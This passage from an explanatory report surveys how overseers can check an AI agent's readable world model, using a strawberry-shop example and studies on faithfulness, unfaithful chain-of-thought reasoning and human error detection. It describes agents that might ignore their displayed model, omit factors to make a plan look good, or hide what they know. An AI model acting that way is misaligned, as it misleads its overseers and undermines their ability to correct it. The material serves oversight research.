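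Ruthenis anticipates this case. All the weights count towards the description length, so he expects a chain of short definitions, each simple given the ones before it, to be shorter overall. His evidence that such chains exist is that people understand complex things by breaking them into parts. His reply therefore depends on whether the rest of the world can be broken down in the same way, and on finding a description close to the shortest, which no general method can do for arbitrary data. Even if both conditions hold, reading the whole model would take longer as it grew, but an overseer interested in one concept could trace its definition back through the chain without reading everything else. Ruthenis compares understanding such a model to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

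Dalrymple and colleagues argue more modestly that once people have written a good specification and developed ways to check that a system meets it, they can reuse both for each new AI system with much less work than repeating a full set of tests. This saves labour only where the new system works in a similar setting, since a model of a fruit shop won't help anyone check an agent that runs a hospital pharmacy.

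### A model of the world doesn't reveal goals

Suppose the overseer adds the spoilage rule and the agent still orders 300 crates. The program now predicts a loss of $1,070, so the agent is evidently not maximising the shop's profit. But the program doesn't show whether the agent is trying to reduce deliveries, increase the supplier's sales or achieve something else. The overseer can narrow down the agent's goals only by comparing its choices with the program's predictions, and many goals may fit the same choices.

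Guaranteed Safe AI largely avoids the problem by checking what the agent does, whatever its goals are, but the agent could still cause harm that the specification doesn't cover. Bengio's team tries to train a Predictor with no goals, although the agents it monitors may still have their own. Ruthenis's plan to keep only the world model would remove the original goals, but people would then need to choose a good goal for the new decision-maker.

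### Other ways to look inside an agent

An agent's written reasoning can reveal a motive that its world model doesn't. For example, the reasoning behind the strawberry order might mention that a single delivery saves $900 in fees. But that reasoning covers only one decision, while an overseer can run the world model, which is a program, to simulate thousands of orders the agent has never placed. Both the reasoning and the world model could omit things that influenced the agent.

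Interpreting the weights could reveal some of those omissions. If a probe showed that the agent's network represents the freshness of fruit, the overseer would know that the missing spoilage rule wasn't simply due to ignorance. But researchers have to know what to look for, and the network may not use what a probe finds. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own design, the Predictor's network could similarly contain beliefs that the Explainer can't put into words.

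Researchers might also extract a readable policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and prove that the policy is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues think this could be easier or harder than building a readable world model, depending on the domain. The rules of chess are short, for example, but a policy that plays chess well is very complex. In the strawberry shop, "Order 30 crates a day" is a complete policy, while a realistic model of the shop's customers, suppliers and weather would be far longer.

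## Can people trust and understand the model an agent shows them?

The checks on the strawberry program relied on two assumptions: that the agent really chose its orders with the program, and that an overseer would understand the program well enough to notice a mistake. Either assumption can be false. A displayed world model is faithful if the agent's actions depend on it. If it isn't, the overseer could add the spoilage rule, see a sensible program, and still receive 300 crates.

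### Agents that can bypass their own model

Some agents choose actions using only the written model. WorldCoder, for example, uses its program to search for plans, so the language model's other knowledge can affect which actions WorldCoder chooses only by changing the program.

In Rodionov's game agents, by contrast, Codex chooses every ordinary move itself and keeps the program alongside. In the verified variant, its files include a plan executor that stops at the first wrong prediction, but the prompts never mention this executor. The prompts instruct Codex to run the checkers, but the controller doesn't enforce this. Codex could therefore write an excellent simulator while choosing its moves by some other reasoning. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) notes that parts of an agent's world model usually sit in its prompts, weights, databases, tools and controller code, so a file may also show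 only part of that model.

If every decision must go through the program, the program is faithful to how the agent decides, but it may be incomplete. A language model that can explain that fruit rots could still leave spoilage out of the program, by mistake or to make a large order look profitable. Another drawback of the restriction is that an agent told about tomorrow's festival can't act on the news until the program includes it.

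### Edit the model and watch what happens

The most direct test of faithfulness is to change the program and see whether the agent's decisions change to match. The edit should be something the agent has no other reason to believe. Adding the true spoilage rule would be a poor test, because an agent that went back to daily orders might be relying on what it already knew about strawberries.

A better test is to add a false rule to the program. In a simulated shop, a tester could add `stock = min(stock, 90)` after the line where the delivery arrives, as if the shop could store only 90 crates and threw the rest away. The original program, without spoilage, predicts a profit of $2,900 for the 300-crate order. The edited program predicts a loss of $3,400 for that order, and the best plan under it is four deliveries of at most 90 crates, for a profit of $2,600. An agent that plans with the program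 will switch to that plan, so one that still orders 300 crates is ignoring the program.

A switch is weaker evidence if the agent can read the file, because it might notice the edit and treat it as an instruction or a test. The edit also leaves the agent's own network unchanged. Researchers can edit facts inside a network too, but *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* points out that changing what a language model stored about cheese didn't change what it stored about particular kinds of cheese. A program, by contrast, applies an edited rule wherever it uses that rule.

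In a second test, which needs no edits, the overseer works out which action the program recommends in each past situation and compares it with what the agent did. Most situations reveal little, because any sensible model would recommend the same action. Suppose an agent agreed with its program in 95 of 100 decisions, but every plausible model gave the same answer in 90 of them. In the other 10, where the models differed, the agent agreed with its program only 5 times. The 5 disagreements might still come from a poor search for plans, so the clearest evidence that the agent isn't using the program is an action that the program predicts will go much worse than an obvious alternative.

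### Recovering a model from behaviour

Overseers would also like to know what the agent believes that its program leaves out. A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, shows that, under certain conditions, they could work this out from its choices. The theorem covers agents that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Let $p$ be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat p$ with

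$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.19 if the agent can handle goals with 11 subgoals, and at most 0.06 if it can handle 101. So the better an agent is at long tasks, the more accurate a model its behaviour must contain, even if nobody designed the agent to have one.

The proof works by making the agent choose between two goals that can't both succeed. In the shop, a tester could offer two buttons. Button A wins if at most $k$ of the next 100 crates left overnight spoil, and button B wins if more than $k$ do. An agent that thinks each crate has a 20% chance of spoiling presses B for every $k$ up to 19 and A from 20 onwards. An agent that believes the shop's program, in which nothing spoils, presses A for every $k$. If the agent switches near 20, it knows about spoilage that its displayed model leaves out.

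The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules stay fixed, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions if $\delta$ is below one half. In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), the agent has to do well only on average over a set of test goals. But the agent must pursue more than immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it reaches with its next action while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

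A more serious limitation for checking a displayed model is that the theorem's method recovers the environment's true rules, which a competent agent's behaviour has to reflect, but an overseer wants to know what the agent believes, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's own model if the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. An agent that deliberately pressed A every time to hide what it knew would violate this assumption. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the recovered model to plan.

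The tester also has to know what the agent is trying to achieve. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments and switches at the point where their expected benefits are equal. The tester can use that point to work out what effects the agent expects, but only if they know how it values the outcomes. Otherwise, they may mistake an unusual preference for an unusual belief.

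Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a wrong model of the world in which its behaviour looks good. So if an agent's displayed model makes its past actions look sensible, that is only weak evidence that the model is right. They propose certifying individual transitions, using independent measurements of the true probabilities. In a maze, their simulated agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when its task involved a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

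These experiments used small artificial worlds, with 20 states in Richens and colleagues' world and 625 in the maze. Neither team compared the recovered model with one that an agent had written down. Probing every case would be impractical even in the strawberry shop, which has about 90,000 combinations of stock and order size if both range from 0 to 300. Overseers could still probe the few transitions that matter most, such as what happens to leftover fruit.

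### Does stated reasoning match what drives the answer?

The closest existing measurements are of the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Like a world model that an agent shows people, this reasoning is useful for oversight only if it includes what influences the agent.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 openly available models questions of opinion or style, along with a hint about the user's preferences. The hint appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as the output of a search of the user's email. It either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material. Among the answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

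All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the hint came from a tool than when it came from a user message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Across all answers given after a hint, every model more often followed the hint without recording the decision when the hint came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this second difference between tools and user messages by at most 7 points. These results are worrying for agents, which get much of their information from tools.

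The researchers counted only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the hint, but this doesn't prove that the hint caused any particular answer. Another language model judged the reasoning, and a second judge found recorded decisions more often but confirmed the main pattern. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that faithfulness depends on the model and the task, and that reasoning can appear faithful while leaving out key factors.

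When a world model is written as a program, developers can make an agent use it to plan and can test whether the agent does. This is much harder with free-form reasoning.

### Do people notice errors in a model they can read?

Even a faithful model helps only if its readers notice its flaws. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula.

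People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting its output, but seeing it made them worse at correcting a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

The details of the formula probably distracted them from the odd apartment. When the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected its mistakes better when they had written down their own estimate first. Both remedies would be easy to use with an agent's world model. However, the participants were members of the public, and professionals checking a model in their own field might do better.

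Training in formal methods helps people check explicit rules, but only somewhat. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, whether every plan that obeyed a set of precise logical rules would win a robot game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time. Answering "yes" every time would have scored about 50%, because "yes" was correct for half of the rule sets. People who knew formal methods did better but tended to be overconfident. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. The team also reviewed 25 papers that called such rules interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

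### Code that passes its checks

An agent's program will often have passed automatic checks before someone reviews it, and this can make errors harder to spot. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks missed. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions.

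The participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience helped, but the seven advanced programmers fixed only 57% of the errors. They and the other participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

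A visible error seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a visible one, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that a long run of correct predictions could make overseers less likely to catch the next error.

Each task involved a single function, with written requirements to check it against. Someone overseeing a world model usually has no complete description of how the world works. Replaying past records gives the same kind of reassurance as the automatic checks, and the faulty strawberry program passed a replay test.

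Experienced programmers seem to know about this risk. Of the 21 users of coding agents surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code.

### What makes a written model hard to read

Long models are harder to understand partly because they take more time to read, but more because their rules interact. Ten rules form 45 pairs that could interact, and a thousand rules form 499,500. PoE-World's small programs for Atari games are easy to read one at a time, but the model's prediction depends on the weighted product of hundreds of them. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were worse at predicting their formula's output than people who saw the two-feature one, even though the eight-feature formula was only a sum.

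Unclear names also make a model hard to understand. If the strawberry program used `x3 = 0.8 * x3` instead of `stock = 0.8 * stock`, it would make the same predictions, but the reader couldn't tell that the line was about spoilage. An agent that optimises only for accuracy therefore has no reason to choose clear names, and GPT-6 Astra did invent its own shorthand in the ARC games. Misleading names are worse. If a variable called `fresh_stock` also counted rotten fruit, the program would still pass every replay test, and the name would reassure even a careful reader.

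Many agents also need a neural network to work out the current state. If the shop counts its crates with a camera, the program's spoilage rule may be correct while the network mistakes mouldy crates for fresh ones. Nobody can find this error by reading the program, so someone has to compare the network's output with the real crates. If the network classifies all of 300 randomly chosen crates correctly, its error rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence, but only for crates and lighting like those in the sample.

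### Letting programs do the reading

Automatic checkers can replace much of this reading. A computer could run the strawberry program on every combination of stock and deliveries up to 300 crates each and demand up to 60, about 5.5 million cases, and check that the program never adds crates that weren't delivered. For larger models, a proof can cover more cases than a computer could run. People then only need to read the specification and trust the checker.

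The specification is usually much shorter than the model, but results from Siu and colleagues suggest that people find specifications hard to check too. A specification also can't cover anything the model leaves out. For instance, if a program doesn't track the age of its stock, nobody can check it against a rule that forbids selling fruit more than three days old.

Another language model could review the program, but it may miss the same things as the model that wrote it. In small tests, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found that AI reviewers caught from 0% to 100% of planted bugs, depending on how much the right answer relied on knowledge from outside the code. For one function, all five reviews missed the planted bug, raised a different concern and declared the code correct.

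Checkers may be more useful for directing people's attention. For the 300-crate order, a checker could report that the plan leaves 270 crates in the shop on the first night, and that the records contain no night with any left over. The overseer then only has to work out what happens to 270 crates of strawberries overnight. The apartment experiments suggest that this kind of warning helps, although they tested it on a formula rather than an agent's plan.

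### When inspection adds assurance

Inspection can prevent a bad decision only if the error appears in what the overseer sees, the overseer notices it, and the agent acts on the correction. Suppose 80% of an agent's serious errors are visible in its program, reviewers notice 39% of those, as in the coding study, and the agent follows 90% of the corrections. If these rates are independent, inspection prevents about 28% of the serious errors. Forcing the agent to plan through the program could raise the share of corrections it follows to 100%, but inspection would then prevent only 31% of the errors. If warnings from a checker instead doubled the share of visible errors that reviewers notice, with the agent still following 90% of corrections, inspection would prevent 56%. The 80% and 90% are invented, since nobody has measured either for a working agent.

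No one seems to have directly tested whether a readable world model also helps people supervise an AI agent. Researchers could plant errors in the world models of several agents and randomly assign reviewers to see the program, a description of it in words, or only the proposed plan and its predicted results. Half of the agents would have to use the program to plan, and the other half could ignore it. The researchers would measure how many harmful plans each group stopped, how many good plans it blocked, and how long it took.
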